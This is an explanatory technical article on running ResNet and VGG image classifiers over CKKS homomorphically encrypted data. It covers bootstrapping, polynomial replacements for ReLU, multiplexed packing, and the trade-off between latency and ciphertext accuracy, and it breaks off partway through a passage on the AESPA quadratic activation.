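# Accuracy and latency when ResNet and VGG classify homomorphically encrypted images

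## How can a server classify an image it cannot read?

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. A server can add and multiply encrypted values, called ciphertexts, without the key that decrypts them. When the key's owner decrypts the result, it matches, or nearly matches, what the same arithmetic would have given on the original numbers. A scheme is *fully* homomorphic (FHE) if such computations can be any length.

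One use of homomorphic encryption is image classification by a third party. A company owns a trained neural network and does not want to give it away. A customer has a picture, perhaps a medical one, and wants it labeled without showing it to the company. Researchers usually test this on ResNet and VGG, two families of image classifiers from the mid-2010s, and find it slow. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, timed a small fraud-detection network on one processor thread. It took about 0.5 milliseconds on ordinary data and 2 seconds on encrypted data, 4,000 times as long. That network has three layers and fits in a single ciphertext. A ResNet or VGG is much deeper, and an encrypted run takes from seconds to hours.

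### The route of one photograph

A customer's phone holds a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels for the server to classify. The phone first generates a *secret key*, which never leaves the phone and is the only key that can decrypt. From the secret key it derives a set of *evaluation keys*, which the server needs to multiply ciphertexts, shift their contents and refresh them. The server can hold the evaluation keys because they cannot be used to decrypt. They often take up several gigabytes, and the phone has to upload them once before the service can start.

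The phone then encrypts the photograph and sends the ciphertext to the server, which stores the network's weights unencrypted. The server computes the network layer by layer without help from the phone, and each intermediate result is another ciphertext that the server cannot decrypt. The last layer produces an encrypted list of scores, one for each class. The server returns this list, and the phone decrypts it and takes the class with the highest score as the label, such as "truck" or "frog".

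*AutoFHE* (Ao and Boddeti, 2023) and *PAPER* (Chielle, Alam and colleagues, 2026) both divide the keys and weights this way. *PAPER* also states the assumption that the server is *honest but curious*, meaning that its operator runs the agreed network correctly but may try to learn whatever it can from the data passing through. Encryption protects the data from a curious operator, but it does not ensure that the operator runs the agreed network, because the customer could decrypt the output of a different network just as easily. *PAPER* claims confidentiality only for the customer's input.

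### What CKKS can do with a vector

Most work on encrypted ResNets and VGGs uses CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors' initials. Cheon, Kim and colleagues designed it in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* for real numbers that are already inexact, such as measurements and pixel values.

A CKKS ciphertext holds a whole vector of numbers. Its length depends on the *ring degree* N, a power of two that the designer picks, and each of the N/2 positions in the vector is a *slot*. With N = 65,536, a common choice for deep networks, there are 32,768 slots. To fill them, the phone applies an inverse Fourier transform to the vector, multiplies the outcome by a large *scaling factor* Δ and rounds to whole numbers. These become the coefficients of a polynomial m. Encryption turns m into a pair of polynomials (b, a) that satisfies

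b + a·s = m + e (mod Q),

where s is the secret key, Q is a very large integer and e is a small random error. Without s, the pair looks like noise.

The error e provides security, and earlier schemes were designed to keep it separate from the message. Cheon and colleagues instead place it below the significant digits of the message and treat it as another rounding error, so decryption returns m + e and the customer gets a slightly wrong answer. By their analysis, a computation loses at most one bit more precision than it would in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The polynomials that replace parts of the network can add to the discrepancy. In *Orion*, Ebel, Garimella and Reagen (2025) compared an encrypted ResNet-20 with the same network running without encryption and found that the outputs differed by about 0.035 on average, which rarely changes which class has the highest score.

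The server has three basic operations, each of which acts on all 32,768 slots at once. It can add two vectors slot by slot, which is fast. It can multiply slot by slot, either by another ciphertext or by a vector of plain numbers such as weights. It can also *rotate* a ciphertext, moving every value k places along and wrapping values from one end to the other. Rotations and products of two ciphertexts are slow because they leave a result that only a different key would decrypt, and the server has to convert it back with an evaluation key.

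### Levels and how to restore them

Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scaling factors. Suppose Δ is 2^40, a pixel is 0.5 and a weight is 0.25. The scheme stores them as 0.5 × 2^40 and 0.25 × 2^40, so their product is 0.125 × 2^80. After a few more multiplications, the numbers would exceed Q. CKKS therefore *rescales* after a multiplication, dividing by roughly 2^40 to get back to 0.125 × 2^40.

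Rescaling uses up part of Q. In RNS-CKKS, the version of the scheme used in practical software, Q is a product of many primes, each close to Δ in size, and every rescaling divides the ciphertext by one of these primes and removes that prime from Q. A ciphertext's *level* is the number of rescalings it has left. A computation that needs ten multiplications in succession has a *multiplicative depth* of ten and uses ten levels, while parallel multiplications share a level. As the level falls, the ciphertext shrinks and operations on it get faster.

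A ciphertext at level zero cannot be multiplied again. Designers can start with enough levels for the whole network, which is called *leveled evaluation*. But more levels mean a larger Q, which requires a larger N to stay secure, and this slows computation and makes ciphertexts bigger. A ciphertext with N = 65,536 and thirty levels takes up about 32 megabytes if the server stores each coefficient in 64-bit words, compared with 3 kilobytes for the original photograph. A phone can send a much smaller ciphertext by starting at a lower level.

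The alternative is *bootstrapping*, an operation that raises a ciphertext that has run out of levels to a higher level without decrypting it. Bootstrapping is a long homomorphic computation that also uses levels, typically 13 to 15 according to Ebel and colleagues. In Ao and Boddeti's configuration, a ciphertext has at most 30 levels and a bootstrap uses 14, leaving 16 for the network.

Bootstrapping is slow. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) puts a conventional bootstrap of 32,768 values at about nine seconds on one processor core and 1.09 seconds on 32 cores, so 32 times the hardware gives roughly eight times the speed. Its own method refreshes 4,096 values in 46 to 83 milliseconds on 192 threads, depending on how many levels it restores (at most nine). A faster bootstrap of fewer values does not necessarily make the network faster, because the network may need more bootstraps, or need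 them more often.

### The networks and the pictures

ResNet and VGG both consist mainly of *convolutions*. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. Each layer applies many filters, producing many new images, or *channels*. In a ResNet, *batch normalization* then rescales and shifts each channel. The scaling factors and offsets are constant after training, so the server's owner can fold them into the convolution's weights, where they add no computation. Next, the network applies an *activation function*, nearly always ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. This sequence of convolution, normalization and ReLU repeats through the network.

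VGG is the older and simpler family. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it as a stack of convolutions with 3-by-3-pixel filters and ReLU after every hidden layer. VGG-11 has eight convolutions and VGG-16 has thirteen. Both end with three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The final layer has no ReLU, so VGG-11 has 10 ReLU layers and VGG-16 has 15. The original networks also shrink the image in five steps by *max pooling*, which keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values. Encrypted versions tend to take the average instead, because a maximum poses the same difficulty as ReLU.

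Adding layers to a plain network improves accuracy only up to a point. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training data. Their remedy was the *residual connection*. A block of two or three layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs F(x) + x, so a block that isn't useful can learn to keep F(x) near zero. On ciphertexts the extra addition adds little computation, but both summands have to be at the same level, which makes it harder to place bootstraps.

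For small images, He and colleagues defined a series of networks with 6n + 2 layers. Each network has an initial convolution, 6n more convolutions in three equal stages, and a fully connected layer. The stages have 16, 32 and 64 filters and work on images of 32, 16 and 8 pixels a side. Setting n to 3, 5 and 7 gives ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-44. Each convolution has one ReLU, so each network has one fewer ReLU than the number in its name. Ao and Boddeti trained these three networks and a slimmed-down VGG-11 to classify small photographs, with the following results before encryption.

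| Network | ReLU layers | Parameters | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 19 | 269,000 | 92.66% |
| ResNet-32 | 31 | 464,000 | 93.46% |
| ResNet-44 | 43 | 658,000 | 93.72% |
| VGG-11 | 10 | 123,000 | 90.53% |

Networks called "VGG-11" may differ greatly between papers. The original has 133 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as this one.

CIFAR-10, the test set in the table, is the standard one in this field. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size but a hundred classes, which makes it much harder. The ResNet-32 that Ao and Boddeti trained for it classifies 70.81% of pictures correctly. ImageNet is closer to what a real service would face, with 1.28 million training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and a thousand classes. Networks usually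 take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

### One convolution, slot by slot

The CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, which fill less than a tenth of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values and needs at least five ciphertexts.

The amount of work a convolution takes depends on the *packing*, the arrangement of values in the slots. In the simplest packing, the phone writes the red channel row by row, then the green, then the blue. The red pixel in row r and column c, counting from zero, goes into slot 32r + c. The pixel to its right is one slot further along, the pixel below it is 32 slots further, and the pixel diagonally below and to the right is 33 slots further.

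The server next applies a 3 by 3 filter to the red channel. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of nine old ones, which sit in nine different slots, and CKKS can only combine values in the same slot. So the server rotates the ciphertext by 33 places, which brings the lower-right neighbour of every pixel into that pixel's own slot. It then multiplies the rotated ciphertext by a plain vector that holds the filter's lower-right weight in every slot, except at the right and bottom edges of the image, where it holds zeros. Without the zeros, a pixel at the end of one row would be combined with one at the start of a later row. The server does the same for the other positions in the filter and adds up the nine products. This takes eight rotations (the centre pixel is already in place), nine multiplications by plain vectors and eight additions. None of the products is multiplied again, so the convolution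 uses one level.

A real layer also sums over its input channels and has many filters. The first layer of ResNet-20 turns three channels into 16, whose 16,384 values fill half the slots. The second and third stages have 8,192 and 4,096 values. Good packings share rotations among channels and keep the slots filled as the image shrinks. Ebel and colleagues treat each convolution as multiplication by one large matrix, which lets them use known methods for reducing rotations. Their entire ResNet-20 uses 836 rotations.

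### Why max(0, x) has no counterpart

Convolutions, batch normalization, average pooling and fully connected layers are all additions and multiplications by known numbers, so CKKS can handle them. An ordinary program computes ReLU by checking the sign of x and taking one of two branches, but the server cannot see the sign of an encrypted x. Computing both outcomes and keeping the right one would require multiplying by a number that is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, which the server would also have to compute from the encrypted x.

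The server can compute only polynomials of x if it is limited to additions and multiplications. ReLU is not a polynomial, since a polynomial that is zero for every negative x is zero everywhere. Every encrypted ResNet or VGG on CKKS therefore replaces ReLU with a polynomial, either one that approximates ReLU over some range of inputs or a simpler one that the designer trains the network to use. A close approximation requires a high-degree polynomial, which uses many levels. ResNet-20 applies its replacement 19 times in a row, which is why it needs bootstrapping.

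### Two ways to count the wait

*Latency* is the time from submitting an encrypted image, or a batch of them, to receiving the encrypted result. *Amortized latency* is the run time of a batch divided by the number of images in it. In one of the designs that Ao and Boddeti measured, a machine with 96 threads took 4,295 seconds to run a ResNet-20 on 96 CIFAR-10 images. The amortized latency was about 45 seconds, but a customer with an image in that batch would have waited about 72 minutes. Sending the image alone would not have cut the wait to 45 seconds, because each image ran on a single thread. Amortized latency affects what a service costs to run, while latency affects whether anyone will use it. Published timings may also leave out part of the wait. Kun notes that the 2 seconds reported for the fraud detector exclude network transfer and the one-time upload of keys.

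The relevant measure of accuracy is *ciphertext accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly when it runs on encrypted inputs. Measuring it takes a great deal of computing. Ao and Boddeti ran all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under encryption, while Ebel and colleagues ran a random sample of 1,000. At accuracies near 93%, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is often larger than the difference between rival methods.

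Because the server cannot compute ReLU directly and bootstraps are so slow, a designer has to decide how closely the substitute should match ReLU and how many bootstraps to use. Each choice gives a ciphertext accuracy and a latency. The designs that no other design beats on both counts form the *trade-off front*. The question is where that front lies, that is, what accuracy a service can offer for a given waiting time.

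## Why does an accurate imitation of ReLU make the network slow?

The first researchers to run a standard ResNet under CKKS tried to match ReLU as closely as they could. With a close enough match, a server's owner can replace the ReLUs in a trained network and run it without retraining it or having access to the training data. The network keeps nearly all of its accuracy, but classifying one small photograph takes from half an hour to several hours. This approach has become the baseline for most later work.

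### A sign built from polynomials

Let sgn(x) be 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Then

ReLU(x) = x · (0.5 + 0.5 · sgn(x)).

For x = 3, the bracket is 1 and the result is 3. For x = −3, both are 0. The remaining difficulty is sgn, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A polynomial is continuous, so it can only approximate this jump with a steep rise.

One way to imitate ReLU is with a single *minimax polynomial*, the polynomial of a given degree whose largest error over an interval is as small as possible. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, fitted these polynomials and found that each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the degree required. They computed polynomials up to degree 200. By extrapolation, an error of at most 2^-13 (about 0.00012) for inputs between −1 and 1 would take degree 1,151.

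They proposed a chain of small polynomials instead, each applied to the output of the one before. A simple example is f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³, which leaves −1 and 1 unchanged and pushes other values towards them. Starting from 0.5, applying f repeatedly gives 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. Starting from −0.5 gives the same numbers with a minus sign. After enough rounds, almost every input ends up near −1 or 1, whichever matches its sign.

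Lee and colleagues use a *minimax composite polynomial*, a chain in which each link approximates sgn with the smallest maximum error possible for its degree on the inputs it is fitted to. The first link is fitted to inputs between −1 and 1, leaving out a small gap around zero. It sends positive inputs into a band around 1 and negative inputs into a band around −1. Each later link is fitted to the two bands produced by the link before it. For an error of 2^-13 in ReLU, the chain has three links, of degrees 15, 15 and 27. Within about 0.002 of zero, the chain passes through values between −1 and 1 and approximates the sign poorly. This adds little error to ReLU, because the formula multiplies the sign by x, which is tiny there. The error bound for ReLU holds over the whole interval.

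The chain would have degree 15 × 15 × 27 = 6,075 if it were expanded into a single polynomial. The server instead evaluates the polynomials one after another, which takes only 25 multiplications of one ciphertext by another.

| Largest error in ReLU | Single polynomial: degree | Multiplications | Chain: degrees | Multiplications | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-6 | 10 | 5 | 3, 7 | 7 | 6 |
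| 2^-8 | 40 | 12 | 7, 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 2^-10 | 150 | 25 | 7, 7, 13 | 16 | 11 |
| 2^-13 | 1,151 | 70 | 15, 15, 27 | 25 | 14 |

The chain pays off only at high precision. At 2^-6 a single polynomial takes fewer multiplications.

The last column matters most for speed. A server can compute a polynomial of degree 15 in four levels by squaring repeatedly to get x², x⁴ and x⁸, then combining these. Computing x^15 by repeatedly multiplying by x would take 14 levels. A polynomial of degree d takes log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up. The three links therefore take 4, 4 and 5 levels, and the final multiplication by x takes one more, for a total of 14. By the same rule, the single polynomial of degree 1,151 would need only 11 levels, so the chain saves multiplications but uses three more levels.

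### Keeping the inputs between −1 and 1

The error bound holds only for inputs between −1 and 1, and values inside a trained network are often larger. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network* that the chain can make a single value outside this range so large that the whole classification fails.

To fix this, the designer can pick a bound B that no value should exceed and replace the approximation r(x) with B · r(x/B). This widens the safe range to [−B, B] but multiplies the largest error by B. The division by B does not have to use up a level. Because ReLU(x/B) equals ReLU(x)/B, the designer can divide the image and the network's constant offsets by B at the start and multiply by B in the last layer.

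Ao and Boddeti estimated the bound B from the training images as 21.26 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which puts the largest error of one ReLU at about 0.0026. Their other networks on CIFAR-10 had bounds between 17 and 30, and lost 0.07 to 0.15 percentage points of accuracy when this kind of approximation replaced ReLU. On CIFAR-100 the bounds were 55 and 63, and the losses were 0.22 to 0.69 points. Larger errors may explain part of that difference, but the top scores are also closer together when there are a hundred classes.

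Estimating B from training images does not guarantee that the ReLU inputs for a customer's image will stay within B. A larger B makes failure less likely but makes every ReLU approximation less precise.

### The level budget

A bootstrap uses 14 of the 30 levels in the configuration described earlier, leaving 16. A convolution with its batch normalization takes two levels, one for the weights and one for a mask (explained below), and ReLU takes 14.

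After a bootstrap the ciphertext is at level 16. ReLU brings it down to level 2 and the next convolution to level 0, so the server has to bootstrap again before it can compute the next ReLU. This repeats at every layer.

The first ReLU is an exception, because the phone can encrypt the photograph at a high enough level to compute it. After the last ReLU, two levels remain for the average pooling and the fully connected layer. A network should therefore need one fewer bootstrap than it has ReLU layers. Ao and Boddeti report 18 bootstraps for ResNet-20 (19 ReLU layers), 30 for ResNet-32 (31), 42 for ResNet-44 (43) and 9 for VGG-11 (10).

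Adding levels would not easily change this. Running two layers between bootstraps would need 32 free levels instead of 16. The primes in the present configuration total about 1,550 bits, and 16 more levels would add over 700. At the same ring degree, Lee, Kang and colleagues used 1,750 bits and a sparser secret key, and reached only 98-bit security, meaning that the best known attack would take about 2^98 steps. The usual standard is 128 bits. The extra levels would require doubling the ring degree, which roughly doubles the work in each operation.

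Small savings within a layer don't help much either. If a convolution took one level instead of two, each layer would use 15 of the 16 levels and would still need its own bootstrap. With convolutions at two levels each, the ReLU polynomial would have to shrink from 14 levels to six before two complete layers could share a bootstrap.

### Four hours, then three

In 2021, Lee, Kang and colleagues reported the first standard ResNet-20 run on CKKS with bootstrapping. They used weights from ordinary training and approximated ReLU with the chain of polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27. Each bootstrap left only 11 levels for the network, too few for a 14-level ReLU, so they bootstrapped once in the middle of each ReLU and once at the end.

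They also gave every channel its own ciphertext. A channel of 32 by 32 pixels fills 1,024 of the 32,768 slots, and bootstrapping so few values is faster than bootstrapping a full ciphertext. But the last stage of the network has 64 channels, and the server had to bootstrap each one separately. One photograph took 1,149 bootstraps, including 22 for an encrypted softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities.

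A bootstrap fails when a hidden random quantity in the ciphertext falls outside the limited range that the bootstrap's approximation covers. Earlier work accepted a failure probability of about 2^-23, but this network runs many bootstraps, and one failure can ruin the entire result. The designers therefore widened the range until the probability fell below 2^-40, which made each bootstrap slower.

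In the 2021 preprint of this work, classifying one image took 14,694 seconds, or about four hours, on a machine with 112 cores and 512 GB of memory. The journal version, *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning With Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2022), reports about three hours and 172 GB on the same processors.

The preprint and the journal version report different accuracies because they used different samples of test images. For the preprint, the team encrypted 75 images. The encrypted network classified 68 correctly (90.67%) and the unencrypted network 67, and the two disagreed on one image. The journal version reports 92.43% with a margin of error of 2.65 points, which corresponds to a sample of roughly 380 images. The unencrypted network scores 91.89% on all 10,000 test images, so the journal's higher figure reflects chance in the sampling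 and does not mean that encryption improved the network. The rate at which the encrypted and unencrypted networks assign the same label is more informative. It was 98.67% in the preprint and 98.43% in the journal version.

In the preprint, convolutions took 34% of the time, ReLU 33% and bootstrapping 30%. A faster design would have to improve all three.

### Filling the empty slots

A year later, *Low-Complexity Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cut the time for the same task from three hours on dozens of threads to 38 minutes on one. Later papers call its design MPCNN, after its *multiplexed parallel convolutions*.

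MPCNN puts all the channels of a layer into one ciphertext. This is difficult because the image shrinks as it passes through the network. The second and third stages of a ResNet each begin with a convolution of *stride* 2, whose filter moves two pixels at a time, which halves the number of pixels per side. On ciphertexts, the server computes the result at every pixel and then multiplies three quarters of the results by zero. The remaining values stay in place, with gaps between them. The 2021 design left these gaps empty, so by the third stage each ciphertext held 64 useful numbers.

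*Multiplexed* packing fills the gaps with values from other channels. After one convolution of stride 2, each block of 2 by 2 slots has room for the same pixel from four channels. After two such convolutions, each block of 4 by 4 slots has room for 16 channels. The 64 channels of the third stage, with 8 by 8 pixels each, fit into 4,096 slots without gaps. The packing is also called *parallel* because the server repeats these 4,096 values eight times to fill all 32,768 slots, and can apply a different filter to each copy.

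Min and Lee, in *Low-Latency Linear Transformations with Small Key Transmission for Private Neural Network*, break such a convolution into steps and count the rotations. Their breakdown for a third-stage layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters is as follows.

1. The server rotates the ciphertext eight times to line up each pixel with its neighbours, as in the single-channel example. All channels and copies move together, so eight rotations are enough for the whole layer. It multiplies the nine versions by weights and adds the products. One pass handles eight filters, one per copy, and eight passes handle all 64.
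2. For each filter there are now 64 partial results, one per input channel, which the server has to add up. It adds the ciphertext to a rotated version of itself, which sums the channels in pairs, then repeats this with the pairs, and so on. Six rounds combine 64 channels, and eight passes make 48 rotations.
3. The correct sums sit among leftovers from the additions. The server multiplies by a mask of ones and zeros to erase the leftovers, and rotates each of the 64 output channels to its place.
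4. Three more rotations, each doubling the number of copies, restore all eight.

The total is 123 rotations. A first-stage layer, with 16 input and 16 output channels, takes 57. A convolution takes two levels because it multiplies by the weights in step 1 and then by the mask in step 3.

Rotations take up most of the run time. *FEnc²* (2026) reports about 4.8 milliseconds for a rotation, against 0.15 for an addition or a multiplication by plain numbers. Each distance of rotation also needs its own evaluation key, and Min and Lee count 29 gigabytes of keys for MPCNN's convolutions. By rearranging the steps, they cut the run time of a convolution by up to 43% at the same depth, and by up to 70% with two extra levels, which the budget above does not allow. *HyPHEN* (2023) alternates between two data layouts so that only every other convolution has to sum channels by rotation, which halves the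 computation for that step.

The new packing had an even larger effect on bootstrapping. With all channels in one ciphertext, one bootstrap refreshes the whole layer, so ResNet-20 needs 18 bootstraps instead of 1,149. Each bootstrap is slower because it refreshes a full ciphertext rather than 1,024 values.

MPCNN classified one CIFAR-10 image with ResNet-20 in 2,271 seconds on one thread. A batch of 50 took about 66 minutes, or 79 seconds per image. Lee and colleagues report 4.67 times lower latency and 134 times less run time per image than before. Both factors use the journal's figure of three hours for the earlier design, not the preprint's four. The customer's wait fell by the factor of 4.67. The factor of 134 comes from processing many images at once, whereas the earlier design spread a single image over its threads. MPCNN also reached 128-bit security and ran ResNet-110, a network with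 109 ReLU layers that nobody had run on CKKS before.

### Removing imaginary parts

Lee and colleagues report on their conference slides that in deep networks the ReLU step diverged with a probability of 25%, producing huge values and a meaningless result.

Each CKKS slot can hold a complex number a + bi. Pixels and weights are real, so b should be zero, but encryption noise and approximation errors leave a small remainder. The ReLU chain is guaranteed to stay within bounds only on real inputs between −1 and 1, and high-degree polynomials grow quickly once the input has an imaginary part. For example, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 27, a standard building block for such approximations, never exceeds 1 in size on that interval, but its size is about 7 at the input 0.1i. A remainder that is negligible in the first layer can therefore grow from one ReLU to the next until the values leave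 the safe range.

MPCNN's *imaginary-removing bootstrapping* removes the leftover imaginary part each time it refreshes the ciphertext. The server computes the complex conjugate of every slot, which turns a + bi into a − bi, then adds it to the original and halves the sum, leaving only a. Conjugation takes about as much work as a rotation, which is little compared with the rest of a bootstrap. According to the slides, the divergence disappeared, even in the deepest networks.

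### One large matrix

The matrices that Ebel and colleagues use in *Orion* further reduce the computation needed for convolutions. Each row of a matrix lists the weights that produce one output value, and each column corresponds to one input value. In the standard method for multiplying an encrypted vector by such a matrix, the server rotates the vector once for each diagonal that is not all zeros, multiplies it by that diagonal, and adds up the products. For a single channel and a 3 by 3 filter, nine diagonals contain weights, and the procedure is the same as the earlier one, with eight rotations and nine multiplications.

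The matrix form allows a shortcut called *baby-step giant-step*. Suppose there are 64 diagonals. The server rotates the input by 0 to 7 positions and reuses these eight versions for every group of eight diagonals. It then moves each group's sum into place with one longer rotation. This takes about 16 rotations instead of 64. The diagonals have to be shifted to match, but they are unencrypted, so the server's owner can shift them in advance with almost no computation.

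With stride 2, the filter moves by two pixels from one row of the matrix to the next, so its weights no longer line up along the diagonals. They scatter over many diagonals that are mostly zeros, and each of those diagonals needs a rotation. Ebel and colleagues solve this by reordering the rows, which changes only where each output value ends up. If the values come out in multiplexed order, the weights line up on a small number of well-filled diagonals again. The matrix also produces no leftover values, so the server needs no mask afterwards. They call this method *single-shot multiplexing*, and it uses one level instead of MPCNN's two.

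| Network (CIFAR-10) | Rotations, MPCNN packing | Rotations, single-shot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1,382 | 836 | 1.65× |
| ResNet-110 | 7,622 | 4,676 | 1.63× |
| VGG-16 | 9,214 | 1,771 | 5.20× |

(The text of the Orion paper gives 1,457 instead of 1,382 for ResNet-20 under the older packing.) VGG-16 gains more because the shortcut saves more on larger matrices. ResNet-20's matrices are often much smaller than a ciphertext, and their diagonals are emptier.

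Running time falls by more than the number of rotations does. When the server rotates the same ciphertext by several distances, it can do the slowest part of the key conversion once and reuse the result, which is called *hoisting*. Ebel and colleagues compared Orion with Fhelipe, another compiler for encrypted programs, on the same machine. For ResNet-20, Fhelipe used 1.7 times as many rotations as Orion, but its convolutions took 335 seconds, compared with 30 for Orion. Part of that difference arose because Orion encodes all the weights in advance, while Fhelipe encodes them during the run.

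Convolutions that take less computation don't reduce the number of bootstraps, because saving one level out of 16 is not enough to skip one. Orion performs 37 bootstraps on ResNet-20, more than MPCNN does, because it sets each one to restore fewer levels.

### Where MPCNN spends its time

Ao and Boddeti measured how much of MPCNN's run time each part takes. They ran batches of 96 images with one thread per image, so each run took much longer than classifying a single image on an otherwise idle machine would.

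| Network | Bootstraps | Bootstrapping | ReLU polynomials | Convolutions and other linear layers | Bootstrapping's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 18 | 7,138 s | 1,067 s | 1,180 s | 76% |
| ResNet-32 | 30 | 12,304 s | 1,708 s | 2,104 s | 76% |
| ResNet-44 | 42 | 18,071 s | 2,385 s | 3,084 s | 77% |
| VGG-11 | 9 | 3,809 s | 639 s | 676 s | 74% |

One bootstrap took between 397 and 430 seconds in all four networks, so the total time closely follows the number of bootstraps. Evaluating the polynomials for one ReLU layer of ResNet-20 took about 56 seconds, and these evaluations together made up only about a ninth of the run. An accurate ReLU makes the network slow because of its depth. Each layer uses 14 levels, which forces a bootstrap that takes seven times as long as evaluating the polynomials.

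The linear layers seem fast here partly because they run at low levels. The software stores each of a ciphertext's 131,072 coefficients as a list of remainders, one for each prime still left in Q. At level 30 there are 31 primes, which makes about four million remainders to process. At level 2 there are three primes and about 400,000 remainders. The time for additions and multiplications grows in proportion to the number of remainders. Rotations also need a key conversion that mixes the remainders with one another, and their time rises fastest. When Min and Lee timed MPCNN's convolutions, they took about twice as long at level 6 as at level 2, the lowest level possible. They took three times as long at level 9 and 11 times as long at the top level.

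MPCNN runs every convolution at level 2, right after ReLU has used up the other 14 levels. A shallower activation function would leave the ciphertext at a higher level, where the convolution would take longer, losing some of the time saved on bootstraps. Ebel and colleagues also found that the time a bootstrap takes grows faster than the number of levels it restores.

Computing ReLU inside the bootstrap keeps it accurate and uses fewer levels. A bootstrap first raises the ciphertext to a larger modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the old modulus q₀ to each value x. It then removes the multiple with a sine function of period q₀, whose output is the same with or without the multiple, and recovers x with an arcsine. *RBOOT*, by Yang, Niu and colleagues, uses the identity ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.5|x|. The sine already yields x. A cosine has the same value for x and −x, so it yields |x|, and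 the server can compute it alongside the sine with little extra computation. ReLU then takes eight levels, compared with 14 to 20 for polynomial chains. In the paper's tests on four networks and the CIFAR images, the networks ran 2.77 times faster and used 81% less memory than with earlier polynomial approximations, and they lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unencrypted network with its original ReLU.

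## Can simpler polynomials replace ReLU without losing accuracy?

The precise ReLU chain takes 14 of the 16 levels that a bootstrap leaves for the network. A quadratic, ax² + bx + c, takes two levels, one to square x and one to multiply by a. A quartic takes three. If convolutions take two levels each, a layer with a quadratic uses four, so four layers fit between bootstraps instead of one, and three fit with a quartic. When Ao and Boddeti put a quadratic into ResNet-20, the number of bootstraps fell from 18 to five.

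The drawback is that polynomials of such low degree match ReLU only roughly. A good quadratic for inputs between −2 and 2 is

p(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x².

The simpler polynomial equals ReLU at −2 and 2, but at zero it gives 0.2 instead of 0. That error is more than a thousand times the precise chain's 0.00012. The server's owner can swap the precise chain into a trained network, but has to train the weights to suit the simpler polynomial.

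### How values escape

Training a deep network with p as the activation is difficult because nothing keeps p's inputs between −2 and 2. In a simplified network where each convolution passes values on unchanged, only the activation acts on them.

| Activation | Input | After layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| p | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
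| p | 6 | 10.4 | 27.0 | 160 | 5,191 | 5.4 million |

In this network, positive values below 2 drift towards 0.5. Values above 2 grow at every layer, slowly at first and then rapidly once the squared term dominates. Researchers call this growth the *escaping activation* problem. Far from zero, a polynomial of degree d grows like x^d, while ReLU only grows like x. Raising the degree improves the fit inside the fitting interval but worsens it outside. One quartic stays within 0.15 of ReLU between −3 and 3, but three layers of it turn 6 into −7.6, then −42, then about −53,000.

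The polynomial p also disrupts the backward pass of training. To update a weight in an early layer, the training software multiplies the slopes of all the activations after it. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1. The slope of p is 0.5 + 0.4x, which is 2.9 at the first layer of the example and about 2,077 at the fifth. The product over all five layers is about 20 million, and a weight update that large destroys what the network has learned.

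One remedy is to penalize large values during training. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) introduced PILLAR, which does this and uses a quartic. PILLAR adds a term to the training loss that rises exponentially when the inputs to an activation leave a chosen range, so the network learns weights that keep them inside. Values could become infinite before the penalty takes effect, so PILLAR also clips them during training, but not afterwards. (Under CKKS the server could not clip them anyway, because clipping needs a comparison.) The quartic stays accurate somewhat beyond the chosen range, which leaves a margin for images that produce larger values than the training images did.

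A network with quadratic activations may not train at all without such a penalty. Chielle and colleagues varied the strength of a similar penalty for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At the weakest settings, the network reached 11 to 15% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

### A quadratic with normalization built in

In *AESPA* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the activation itself controls the size of the values. The team designed it for protocols in which the customer's computer helps with the activations, and other teams later used it under CKKS.

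AESPA builds its quadratic from the first three *Hermite polynomials*:

h₀(x) = 1, h₁(x) = x, h₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2.

If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the product of any two different polynomials among these averages zero, and the square of each averages one. The best weight for each polynomial is therefore the average of ReLU(x) · hᵢ(x). The three weights are 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, 0.5 and 1/√(4π) ≈ 0.282. The weighted sum has the smallest mean squared error of any quadratic on such inputs, and it matches the p(x) used above apart from rounding.

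Inputs in a real network do not keep a standard deviation of 1, so AESPA normalizes each Hermite polynomial separately. During training, the software computes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of hᵢ(x) over the current batch of images, for each channel. The activation is then

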